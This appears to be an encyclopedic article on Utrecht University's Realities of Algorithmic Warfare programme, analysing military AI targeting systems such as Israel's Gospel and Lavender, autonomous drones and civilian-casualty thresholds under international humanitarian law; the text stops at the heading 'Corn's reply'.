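# The Realities of Algorithmic Warfare project at Utrecht University

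## The project, its researchers and its question

Realities of Algorithmic Warfare (RAW) is a research programme at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Its members study how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence, especially software that helps people choose targets, and how this affects civilians and the laws of war. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer, and Lauren Gould, a conflict scholar, lead it. Utrecht University's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare* lists the central questions: why and how militaries build these systems, where they test them, how autonomous the systems really are, how they affect civilians and public accountability, and how states should regulate them. The word "realities" refers to the researchers' method of studying what particular armies do with particular systems, rather than what manufacturers promise or critics fear.

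### People, funding and origins

Utrecht University's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare Programme* dates the project from 1 December 2022 to 1 January 2027 and lists three funders by their initials: IOS (Institutions for Open Societies, a research theme within the university), UGLOBE (the university's Centre for Global Challenges) and FWO (Fonds Wetenschappelijk Onderzoek – Vlaanderen, the research foundation of Flanders, Belgium). The funding amounts are not public, and the university has not announced a successor programme.

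One strand of the research seems likely to continue past the project's end date. The FWO grant went to Gould and Marijn Hoijtink, an international relations scholar at the University of Antwerp, for a project called Tracing the Realities of Algorithmic Warfare. It funds a PhD researcher and fieldwork among advanced militaries and in Ukraine and Gaza, according to Utrecht University's *Does AI really reduce casualties in war?*. The job site AcademicJobs lists the project as running from 2025 to 2028. This is weak evidence, but the dates fit a four-year doctoral post.

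Accounts of who leads RAW differ. Utrecht University currently names Dorsey and Gould as leaders, with Hoijtink and the PhD candidate Linde Arentze as members. The University of Antwerp says Hoijtink co-leads it with Gould, and Utrecht called RAW "Gould's project" when it announced the Flemish grant. The programme and the grant have nearly identical names, which probably explains some of the disagreement. The researchers also divide the work. Gould, Hoijtink and Arentze write together about how armies build and use the systems, while Dorsey writes about the law, often with co-authors from outside the programme.

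According to Utrecht University, Dorsey also edits the international law blog Opinio Juris as its managing editor, serves as an expert on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and sits on the executive board of Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm from military action. These posts are neither improper nor unusual for a legal scholar who has also practised. But Airwars is also a partner of RAW, so its casualty figures or an Opinio Juris post cannot provide fully independent confirmation of a RAW publication.

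RAW grew out of Intimacies of Remote Warfare, an older Utrecht programme that Gould founded with Jolle Demmers. They use "remote warfare" to mean fighting at a distance, with air strikes, special forces, contractors and local partner troops instead of large armies on the ground. They worried that a war escapes public scrutiny at home when none of the country's own soldiers die in it. Much of the early work concerned Hawija, an Iraqi town where a Dutch air strike in June 2015 killed 70 people and destroyed more than 400 buildings. The researchers were therefore interested in civilian harm, and in what the Dutch defence ministry admits to, before they became interested in algorithms.

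The new programme was presented to a wider public on 15 February 2023, in a session at the first global summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Dutch government hosted in The Hague. Intimacies of Remote Warfare called the session "packed". Its three panels covered development and deployment, impact, and responsible use. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2023) lists ten speakers, including a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy. The centre's research director, Tim Sweijs, told the audience that AI was changing war "not yet through Battalions of Anthropomorphic Terminators" but through existing military applications.

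Many members of RAW's current network sat on those panels. Its academic partners include the AutoNorms project at the University of Southern Denmark, Hoijtink's Platform Wars project in Antwerp, a project on great power competition and remote warfare at Royal Holloway in London, and the political theorist Elke Schwarz. It also works with HCSS, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and Amnesty International. RAW produces journal articles, reports, conference papers, op-eds, podcasts, documentaries and radio performances. Every other year it also offers a course in which students work with the partners. Dorsey has appeared in a CNN documentary and has written a policy note and a submission to the United Nations.

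### The systems, the rules and the targeting cycle

All this work concerns two kinds of technology. An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets, weapons or timing to people who then decide. For example, it might rank buildings by the likelihood that a fighter sleeps there. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An example is a drone that flies to a district, then selects and attacks a vehicle on its own. Autonomous weapons need not contain AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some classifications include landmines.

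International humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought, applies to both. Three of its rules matter most here.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and at military objectives.
- **Precautions in attack:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets and to avoid or minimise harm to civilians.
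- **Proportionality:** the law bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Whether an attack meets the proportionality rule depends on what a commander could reasonably expect before the strike, so the death toll does not prove the attack lawful or unlawful. The quality of the commander's information therefore matters legally as well as practically.

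US and NATO forces organise this work in a targeting cycle of six phases. The commander sets the aims. Staff develop targets by finding and vetting the people and objects whose loss would serve those aims. They then work out which weapons or other means suit each target. The commander decides and assigns forces. Those forces plan and carry out the mission. Analysts then assess the result, and their assessment informs the next round.

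A strike thus comes at the end of a long chain of smaller judgements. Blanchard and Bruun, who work at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condense the cycle into four phases and identify where each of the two technologies is used. Autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is under way. Decision-support systems reportedly already help to nominate and rank targets beforehand, track them during the mission and assess damage afterwards. Setting the overall aims is the only phase in which their use is still mostly an aspiration. If software wrongly flags a civilian while staff are developing targets, that person may be on a list long before anyone prepares a weapon.

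### From opportunities and risks to civilian harm

RAW's focus on civilians developed after the project began. In January 2023, Intimacies of Remote Warfare announced a project on AI, which it said "brings opportunities as well as serious risks". It said academic and policy debates tended to focus on the threat of fully autonomous weapons making life-and-death decisions. The project would ask more concrete questions: who builds the systems, what problems they are meant to solve, and how operators train. Its stated purpose was still an informed debate about autonomous weapon systems. Gould, Dorsey and Dennis Jansen, a PhD candidate in media studies, ran it.

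The current description no longer mentions opportunities. It describes the technology as posing "serious risk to civilians" and puts civilian harm first among the effects that the researchers study. Gaza has replaced Mali in the list of battlefields. In 2023 the programme wrote that developers promised "speed and precision", but it now mentions only the promise of speed. The first example listed is Habsora, an Israeli system for generating targets in Gaza.

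The programme lists Habsora among "weapon systems capable of autonomously identifying targets", next to loitering munitions and drone swarms. But by the definitions above it is decision support, since it recommends targets and people decide. The looser wording suits a programme about creeping autonomy, but it blurs the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons, on which much of the legal argument depends.

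The change follows events, and a programme on algorithmic warfare could hardly have ignored Gaza. But the researchers now start from a firmer expectation than they did in 2023. When Gould and Hoijtink won the Flemish grant, before the fieldwork it was to fund, Gould already called the claim that AI reduces civilian casualties "highly questionable" and said that faster targeting was likely to increase harm. That may well be right, but it is still a hypothesis, and the fieldwork has to be able to contradict it.

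### The Dutch army's data centre

An early article, *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* (2023), shows how the group works when it has good documents. In it, Gould, Hoijtink, Martine Jaarsma and Jack Davies reconstructed the short history of the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), a data unit that the Dutch army set up in March 2020, a week after the first COVID-19 lockdown. "Information manoeuvre" is the Dutch defence ministry's phrase for gathering and analysing information fast enough to act and fight on it.

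The unit's official task was to build a picture of the pandemic. Its staff came largely from an army intelligence unit that had been trying since December 2019 to train soldiers on the live internet, but had met legal objections. Dutch forces may collect open-source data widely on missions abroad, but at home privacy law lets them process personal data only when another state body formally asks for help and they obtain an exemption. The pandemic seemed to offer a way around these limits. Over one weekend, the army reassembled the same people in the same barracks under a new name.

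At first the unit did useful and fairly dull work, such as predicting which hospitals would run short of respirators and masks. Its commander also wanted it to practise predicting how citizens felt and would behave. Lawyers in the army and at the ministry replied that the legal basis was "razor thin at best". Increasingly senior officers asked the lawyers to "adopt a constructive attitude". Staff at the national counterterrorism coordinator agreed to submit a request for help, and the unit began work before anyone had approved it.

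Military lawyers told the unit to avoid personal data in the meantime, which proved almost impossible, so its members looked for someone else to collect the data. HCSS, later a partner of RAW, told one member by email that the army could use its data lab. Another member suggested Meltwater, a commercial marketing tool that searches news and social media for chosen terms and scores the sentiment around them. The unit saw Meltwater as a way around the restriction because its analysts never opened the posts themselves.

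The unit used such tools to monitor anti-vaccination campaigners, Black Lives Matter, opponents of 5G and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. It sent weekly disinformation reports and alerts about planned demonstrations to the counterterrorism coordinator, the justice ministry and the national police, none of which had formally requested them. A police officer wrote back "very impressed" and asked to add a colleague to the mailing list. By the end of June 2020 the unit had about forty people.

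The ministry's policy department had meanwhile refused to sign the coordinator's request. In August senior officials told the unit to stop sending out reports, but in October the army commander approved a permanent version of the unit. The defence minister halted its work only after the newspaper NRC Handelsblad exposed it on 16 November 2020. In February 2021 the ministry's own lawyers concluded that the unit had broken the law.

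Gould and colleagues worked from more than 400 emails, minutes and orders dating from December 2019 to March 2021. The government had released these documents, 1,600 pages in all, after a freedom of information request on behalf of the newspaper. The researchers coded them in detail and analysed them using "assemblage" theory, a social science approach that treats an institution as something people must continually hold together. They concluded that three habits held the unit together and protected it from critics: entrepreneurialism (starting things without waiting for the bureaucracy), informality (making agreements in person and through friendly contacts) and experimentation (calling the work a trial, so that a breach becomes a lesson learnt). All three habits persisted after the unit was closed. In December 2022, an independent commission confirmed that the unit had lacked a legal basis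 and suggested making the law more flexible.

This is a very strong history of one unit. It draws on emails from the time, which record the lawyers' objections and the pressure that followed. Gould and colleagues also criticise a think tank from their own circle. Some of the wider claims have less evidence behind them. Gould and colleagues say they identified the three habits inductively, but Intimacies of Remote Warfare records that Prototype Warfare, an earlier project Gould and Hoijtink ran with Davies and Jansen, had already listed two of them, entrepreneurialism and experimentation. Gould and colleagues present the unit as representative of Western militaries based on one well-documented case and some parallels. They also leave open what the police did with the reports.

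The article's connection to war is mainly one of intent. The founding order said that the army would gain experience for military operations, but nobody in the article selects a target. The article contributes to RAW's question by showing how, at a stage before targeting, legal limits that look firm on paper gave way through small accommodations among colleagues, most of whom thought they were helping in an emergency. The Dutch Research Council, which is not among RAW's listed funders, paid for the research, so the article belongs to the programme through its authors and subject.

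### Decision support or autonomous weapons

RAW's researchers think that systems already in use deserve more attention than the fully autonomous weapons that dominated the debate in 2023. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze, who work at universities that partner with RAW, make a similar point in *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles*, observing that most of the debate on algorithmic warfare has concerned autonomous weapons, even as military software spreads.

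The SIPRI comparison is less closely connected to the project, though Dorsey was among the experts who commented on it. Blanchard and Bruun see the main difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems as how harm comes about. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Preventing harm from the weapon therefore requires control over its design and use, such as limits on target types, area and duration, while preventing harm from the software depends on whether users can challenge or disregard what they see. The danger with the software is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which can leave the human as a passive approver.

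They also show that the same hardware can fall into either category, depending on its setting and the orders given. Operators of the US Patriot air defence system, for example, can engage each target themselves or switch to an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets on its own.

Blanchard and Bruun write that states could bring decision support into the existing talks on autonomous weapons, open a separate process for it, or give it no special treatment. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on political will. They do not settle which technology matters more. Their analysis does support RAW's emphasis in one respect, since decision support is used in far more of the targeting cycle. It also counts against studying the two separately.

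The hypothetical weapon was in use by July 2026. On 6 July a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been choosing its final target without a human. Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, summarises the evidence in *NYT* (2026). The attack involved about six drones, which had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. One was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that showed which kinds of object it was trained to attack.

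The investigators were all Ukrainian, so they belonged to one side of the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone used in the fatal attack. Still, the missing antennas rule out radio control, and that conclusion does not depend on anyone's reading of code. They leave open the possibility of control through a fibre-optic cable, which both sides also use, and Meduza does not report whether the investigators looked for one.

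"Fully autonomous" here means that the drone itself picked the tank to attack. An operator had sent it to a particular petrol station, and developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. According to The Insider, it could not get round a nearby building and blew up short of its target. It meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system because it selected its target after launch. But people had already made the choice that put civilians in danger, to attack a petrol station in a city. The duty of precaution includes calling off an attack when it becomes clear that it would break the rules. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone's autonomy meant that nobody could have done this after launch.

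This may not have been the first such killing, despite the headlines. In Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), experts call these the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea. Meduza says no deaths have been reported from them, but a June headline reads *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). It is safer to describe the three deaths as the "first reported civilian deaths".

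In 2023, RAW's founders complained that debate dwelt too much on fully autonomous weapons. The Zaporizhzhia strike has made that complaint outdated, but their question, "How autonomous are they in reality?", still has to be asked about the strike. Answering it means assigning responsibility to an operator and to developers as well as to a machine. The legal scholar Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that by early September 2026 more than 70 states had backed moving ahead with treaty negotiations on such weapons.

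Moffett nonetheless judges that AI used in decisions about strikes has so far been deadlier for civilians than killer robots. That is probably right, since killer robots have been reported to cause three civilian deaths, but the deaths caused by AI in strike decisions are hard to count. Where a person approves each strike, the number of deaths the software added depends on what the same officers would have bombed without it.

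## Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Dorsey and the programme's social scientists have both written about this problem in Gaza, discussing three Israeli decision-support systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Where's Daddy? tracks people on a target list and alerts officers when one of them comes home.

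### What intelligence officers described

Most public knowledge of how officers used these systems comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham. They appeared in +972 Magazine, a non-profit outlet run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. For *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the Gospel recommended attacks on private homes where suspected militants lived. One source from the army's targets division said that staff worked from a checklist and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

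The second report, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, followed in April 2024 and drew on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and anyone above a set threshold became a proposed target. It marked as many as 37,000 people. In the first weeks, officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. They checked only that the person was a man, since the army knew of no female operatives and treated a woman's name as a sign of error. Another system, Where's Daddy?, then detected when the man returned home, and the air force bombed the house, usually with cheap unguided bombs if the target was junior.

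### The army's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a reply in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. The IDF describes the Gospel as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says an entry in it is not enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then weighs the expected civilian harm from that attack before deciding whether to strike.

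The army calls it "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously, but Abraham's sources did not quite say that. They described people taking seconds to approve the machine's selections. The army also described what the regulations permit, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so both accounts could be largely accurate.

The army's statements have also shifted. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but by June 2024 the army said its tools could not generate targets on their own. Its distinction between a database of militants and a target list is also weak. GPS Daily's *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* points out that Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of supposed members is in effect a list of potential targets.

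### The legal argument

Dorsey first responded the day after the Lavender report, on Opinio Juris, the blog she helps to run. She wrote the post with Marta Bo, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague who is not a member of RAW. *The 'Need' for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) starts from precautions in attack, which include taking constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation. Bo and Dorsey find it hard to see how officers with "no time to delve deep into the target" could take these precautions.

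They then explain why having a person at the end of the process may not help much. People tend to act when given an option, even if waiting would be better, so a longer list of targets is likely to lead to more strikes. Automation bias makes officers trust the list, and haste makes the bias worse. The software also misses fighters and flags civilians, and it will flag more civilians if its training data contain too few examples of people who are not targets. Cities at war are much less orderly than the data developers use to build and test such systems.

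Bo and Dorsey also question the value of speed. Armies want to observe, orient, decide and act faster than the enemy. Critics trace this idea to specific tactical settings such as air-to-air combat. In a crowded city, an attacker who waits may see more and have more options.

Bo and Dorsey quote a source who said that the army sometimes shelled a wide area around a phone signal to save time, killing civilians. This is evidence of haste, but it fits their argument badly because the source did not mention AI. They rightly say that fast decisions raise legal concerns with or without software, but this makes it harder to say what the software added.

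*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025), a 45-page article in the journal International Law Studies, explains how armies carry out the duty of precaution within the targeting cycle, examines the reported Israeli systems as a case study, and analyses how bias, system error and speed distort human oversight more generally. The Gospel and Lavender are used in target development, while Where's Daddy? is used later, when forces are looking for the moment to strike. Fire Factory helps to plan air strikes quickly. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean research institute in Barcelona, dates the tool's first use in combat to 2021.

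Dorsey and Bo argue that such tools do more than assist, because identifying, selecting and nominating targets are core parts of targeting. Software that does this work can constrain or even exclude human judgement in legally significant decisions. Their argument is persuasive because the software has already classed people as fighters by the time a commander receives their names and decides what to do about them. The rule of distinction requires that judgement, and if the officers in between checked only that each target was male, no human made it.

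Among the army's defenders, the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) discusses, call the use of these tools only "a very preliminary" part of the process. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, likewise says that the army confines them to early intelligence gathering and that legal advisers later check both the facts and the law. The strength of this defence depends on whether the later reviewers go back to the raw intelligence or rely on the file from the earlier stage.

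*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) shows that people can prevent mistakes at several stages, not only at the last human check. Before the software classifies anyone, people decide which groups the army may lawfully attack, whether to use software to find their members, and which features will count as signs of membership. Afterward, someone still has to locate the right person. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, and that some precautions don't involve the operator. This weakens any argument that rests on the operator's haste alone, because even an hour per name might not make up for badly chosen features.

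*The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Schmitt, 2024), a legal analysis by Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, also starts from +972's reporting. It was written for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Wolf lists it, along with Bo and Dorsey's post and an essay by Dahan and Mimran, among the pieces that underline the need to verify targets. Critics and defenders of Israel's methods therefore both accept a duty to verify targets, and disagree mainly about the factual question of whether the army fulfilled it.

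Dorsey and Bo want regulators, armed forces and engineers to address decision support as well as autonomous weapons. The 2024 post proposed legal reviews of the systems and discussions in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee and at the next REAIM summit. Unlike Blanchard and Bruun, Bo and Dorsey advised against adding decision support to the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons, because a wider mandate might stall them.

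### Twenty seconds a name

One officer told Abraham that reviewing each target took about 20 seconds at this stage. At that pace, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, and ten people working eight-hour days would finish in under three days. If they spent an hour on each name instead, they would need more than 460 working days, so an army could save a great deal of time by trusting the list.

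The 37,000 and 20-second figures are weak evidence about any single decision. Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but nobody has reported how many of them officers reviewed or attacked. The 20 seconds come from one officer's account of one check. They do not include earlier intelligence work, the estimate of civilian deaths or the commander's decision, and a particular man may have had a thick file or none. Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones* says that officers "have just 20 seconds" to decide, but the officer described how much time he or she chose to invest, so it is unclear whether anyone imposed a limit. Still, 20 seconds is too little time to test a machine's basis for classifying a man as a militant. If the other checks were missing, as the officers said, this check could not replace them.

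Early in the war, the army reportedly checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found 90% of them correct. At that rate, 3,700 people on the whole list would have been wrongly marked. If the sample was 300 names drawn at random, the true number could plausibly be between about 2,400 and 5,000. Bo and Dorsey extend the 90% figure to "individuals or objects", but the sample contained only people. The rate also leaves out the relatives and neighbours who were in the same buildings as correctly identified men when the bombs fell.

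*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges that machine learning could in theory give analysts a much more accurate picture of a target. But it reports no sign that the army had a way to correct the model while it was in use.

### From civilians back to developers

Unlike the lawyers, Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink ask how the systems change the people who use them and the people who live under them. In *Gaza War*, an April 2024 article for The Conversation, they argued that research should start from the officers who carry out the violence and the civilians who suffer it. A long Dutch article in the magazines De Groene Amsterdammer and Knack traced responsibility for civilian harm back through the officers to the companies that develop the technology.

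Gould and her co-authors rely on +972 for the officers' testimony. They write of 13 Israeli officials "working with" the three systems, a figure that seems to combine Abraham's two groups of sources, one of seven and one of six. But some of the seven had left the service and spoke about earlier wars, and the two groups may overlap. One officer claimed to have "zero added value as a human". Another said that even when you could not be sure the machine was right, you knew that "statistically it's fine". Gould and her co-authors conclude that a reassuring accuracy rate lets people trust the system, and that a human in the loop cannot serve as the main safeguard.

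That conclusion is sound for the kind of review these officers described, with huge lists, little time and no duty to look at the evidence. It does not follow that human review must fail when an analyst has an hour, the raw intelligence and the authority to refuse.

"Tracing Algorithmic Harm", a paper by the same three researchers, covers military AI from its design in technology companies to its effects on civilians. The examples of deployment in Intelligence Explosion's podcast episode with Gould, *The Algorithmic Kill Chain*, include Microsoft's Azure cloud service and the Pentagon's Project Maven. Gould told Utrecht University that responsibility gets lost along this chain, with officers blaming the technology, companies saying they cannot control how customers use it, and governments often denying that they use it.

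Their clearest example of a link to a particular company is the case of the poet Mosab Abu Toha. Israeli soldiers detained him at a checkpoint as he fled, and he was allegedly tortured. The New York Times later reported that the army's facial recognition, used with Google Photos, had wrongly identified him and hundreds of other Palestinians as Hamas. This is good evidence that a consumer product can be used in a war and that the resulting system makes serious mistakes, but it does not connect Google to Lavender or the Gospel.

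The last part of the argument concerns harms that casualty figures do not show. Lavender reportedly treated frequent changes of phone or address as signs of militancy. People who flee bombing change address and pass their phones to relatives, so trying to survive could make them look like militants. The claim is plausible, and an army could test it with its own data, but the article does not identify anyone who was killed for this reason.

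Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink also describe a "psychic imprisonment" in which people in Gaza know that the army watches them constantly but cannot know which behaviour will mark them as targets. The article offers no interviews or clinical evidence for this. The fear would be reasonable, but separating its effects from those of bombardment, hunger and displacement would take careful fieldwork. When the Flemish grant was announced, Gould acknowledged the need for more research, telling the university "We will explore this further", but added that the researchers were already observing it. The article also wrongly gives the number of injured as 766,000, about ten times the figure that +972 reported that month.

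### Anonymous sources and permissive rules

All of this work relies on anonymous sources, though some of the evidence has firmer backing. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, described the army's target-producing "machine" on the record, and the head of the intelligence unit 8200 wrote under a pseudonym in 2021 that such technology would remove a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Wolf cites both +972 and a December 2024 Washington Post investigation for Lavender's scoring and for the check that targets were male. The Post investigation provides some corroboration if it had its own sources. Wolf still treats the facts as disputed and uses the two systems only as an illustration.

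Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) draws on official statements, army publications, press reports and interviews with experts and journalists. Its researchers also found operational data that the army had apparently posted by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data related to how the army monitored people's movements and projected civilian harm in each area. The researchers judged phone-location data too inaccurate to guide attacks, especially once bombing had damaged the network. But they could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

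The more difficult objection is that permissive rules could explain the deaths without any AI, and much of the evidence for this comes from +972's own reporting. Half of the targets Israel hit in the first five days (1,329 of 2,687) were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Sources said these strikes were meant to put pressure on civilians, and the army had used the category since 2014. Commanders also reportedly accepted far more civilian deaths per strike than before. Truthout's *Israel Leveled Entire Blocks in Gaza When Unable to Locate Target* summarises a later +972 investigation, which found that the army bombed whole blocks when it lacked intelligence on a target's location. The technology journalist Brian Merchant says "The problem isn't with the AI" in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*.

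RAW's researchers have made the software's effect look larger than the figures justify. Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink attribute to intelligence officers the claim that the Gospel took the army from 50 targets a year to 100 in a day, and Gould has since presented this as the difference between the years before the 2023 war and the war itself. The claim was Kochavi's, and he was describing an 11-day operation in 2021. Fifty a year was also never a wartime rate. In 2014, five years before the army founded its AI targeting centre, it struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in 51 days, more than 100 a day. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war it struck 15,000, or about 430 a day. The daily rate was roughly four times that of 2014, whereas the comparison with 50 a year suggests an increase of more than 700 times.

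The software probably mattered more for keeping the target list full. Former officers said that in earlier wars the air force ran out of worthwhile targets after ten days to three weeks. In 2023 it did not, and one of Abraham's sources described another 36,000 names waiting. But the list could grow that long only because commanders had decided that the home of almost any Hamas member was worth bombing, which sources said had not been regular practice before. The software helped to find those homes at a rate that analysts working by hand would have struggled to match.

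Downey (2025) warns in *The alibi of AI* that the technology can serve as an excuse for the political choices behind a war, which is a good reason to keep commanders' decisions in any account of it. The army told the Washington Post, according to The Jerusalem Post, that its tools had if anything "minimized collateral damage". The army is in the best position to prove this because, according to five of Abraham's sources, its target files record how many civilians an attack on a home is likely to kill. It could start by comparing those estimates for targets that the software suggested and targets that analysts found unaided.

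## Civilian casualty limits and the proportionality rule

An army that estimates how many civilians an attack will kill can set a limit above which an officer must ask permission to attack. Dorsey argues that such limits distort the judgement the law requires of commanders, and that AI decision-support systems will make the distortion worse. She makes this argument in a policy note, *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), and in a longer article for the International Review of the Red Cross. In both, she uses the term "human(e)" judgement to mean that a person should make the judgement and that it should be humane.

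### Precautions before proportionality

In the longer article, proportionality is a last safeguard. A commander must first take precautions, such as checking the target again, using a smaller bomb or choosing another hour. The commander considers whether the harm would be excessive only if some harm still looks unavoidable. The order matters because an officer who starts with proportionality, judging whether 18 expected deaths are too many for the target, may never consider whether precautions could reduce the number to six.

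Few people dispute that precautions should come before the proportionality judgement. Pentagon briefing slides, the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), list five questions to answer before a strike. Has the commander identified the target? Are there civilians within the weapon's range? Could another weapon or method reduce the harm? If not, how many people will the strike kill or injure? Is that number excessive, and must a higher commander decide? *Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities* notes that even Geoffrey Corn, a retired US Army lawyer who defends casualty thresholds, has argued that putting precautions first "will often be better aligned with instinctive military logic" than the vaguer proportionality rule.

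The law gives no formula for "excessive", so commanders must judge each case in good faith. Dorsey accepts that this judgment is hard and thinks it should be hard.

### From village scores to casualty thresholds

Dorsey traces the military habit of turning such judgements into numbers to the Vietnam War. The US Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control, to show how far the countryside had been pacified. Its inputs were subjective and sometimes manipulated, so the scores were less reliable than they looked. Critics named the underlying error after Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. People who make it measure what they can and treat the rest as unimportant.

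In the same period planners began to estimate collateral damage, the military term for incidental harm to civilians and their property. They first estimated damage to buildings, and later deaths. According to the Joint Staff slides, analysts multiply the area a weapon would affect by the likely population density, using separate figures for day and night, and then by a casualty factor. The method leaves out passing cars, pedestrians and weapons that malfunction. *CJCSI 3160.01* (2009), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction from the same year, warns commanders not to mistake the results for "ground truth".

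AI decision-support systems thus entered a process that already relied on numbers. Dorsey claims that the systems speed up this process and make its results look more objective than they are.

If the estimated civilian casualties from a strike fall below a set threshold, the commander on the spot may decide whether to carry it out. If the estimate is higher, the decision goes up the chain of command, sometimes as far as the defence secretary or the president.

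In the longer article, Dorsey writes that the United States introduced this metric in 2011, but also reports a threshold of 30 in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began in 2003. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, the limits were introduced after September 2001 and had acquired the name "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" by 2011. In its investigation of the 2003 air war, Human Rights Watch wrote that Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, reportedly had to approve any strike estimated to cause more than 30 civilian casualties. The 2009 instruction also mentions "collateral damage thresholds". The practice therefore predates 2011, although that is a reasonable date for the name.

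Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel, told Defense Daily that the limits grew out of a dispute over a proposed strike on 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. A Predator drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, and General Charles Wald wanted to strike. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around Omar were civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree in advance on how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. With a limit of six, for example, a commander could tell the lawyers that four was acceptable.

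Later limits varied with the target. Gersten recalls a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. The limit was also zero for most targets during much of the war against Islamic State (IS), though a strike that might kill civilians was still allowed with senior approval. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill In Syria* reports that a coalition strike at Hatra in Iraq broke the limit. The rules loosened in 2016. Defense Daily dates the change to the end of the year, but Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported it in April.

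The Pentagon dropped the thresholds from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "effective or useful".

In Gaza, the reported limits for junior targets were much higher. Dorsey quotes an Israeli officer who told +972 Magazine that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, and kill 20 civilians in doing so, "even without special permission". The magazine's report on Lavender gave limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for junior members and more than 100 for some senior commanders. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel had loosened its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and tightened them again the following month.

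### How a limit of twenty could mislead

In an invented case, an analyst finds a mid-level militant in an apartment building late one evening. The planned bomb would reach 24 civilians and is assumed to kill three-quarters of those within reach, or 18 people. Surveillance suggests that the man will stay until noon the next day. By ten in the morning, most of the neighbours will have gone to work or school, leaving eight civilians within reach and an estimated six deaths.

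With a limit of 20, the commander alone can approve the evening strike, which would kill 18 civilians. The duty of precaution still requires the commander to wait, whether or not 18 deaths would be excessive, because waiting would spare 12 people with little military disadvantage. The matter may feel settled because the limit, which is not part of the law, makes 18 deaths look like a permitted number instead of a large one.

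With a limit of ten instead, the commander would have needed a superior's approval for the evening strike but not for the morning one, and so would have had a reason to wait. Software could weaken that incentive. If it shows within seconds that an estimate is "within limits", next to a queue of further targets, a busy commander has less reason to look for a better time to strike.

### Corn's reply

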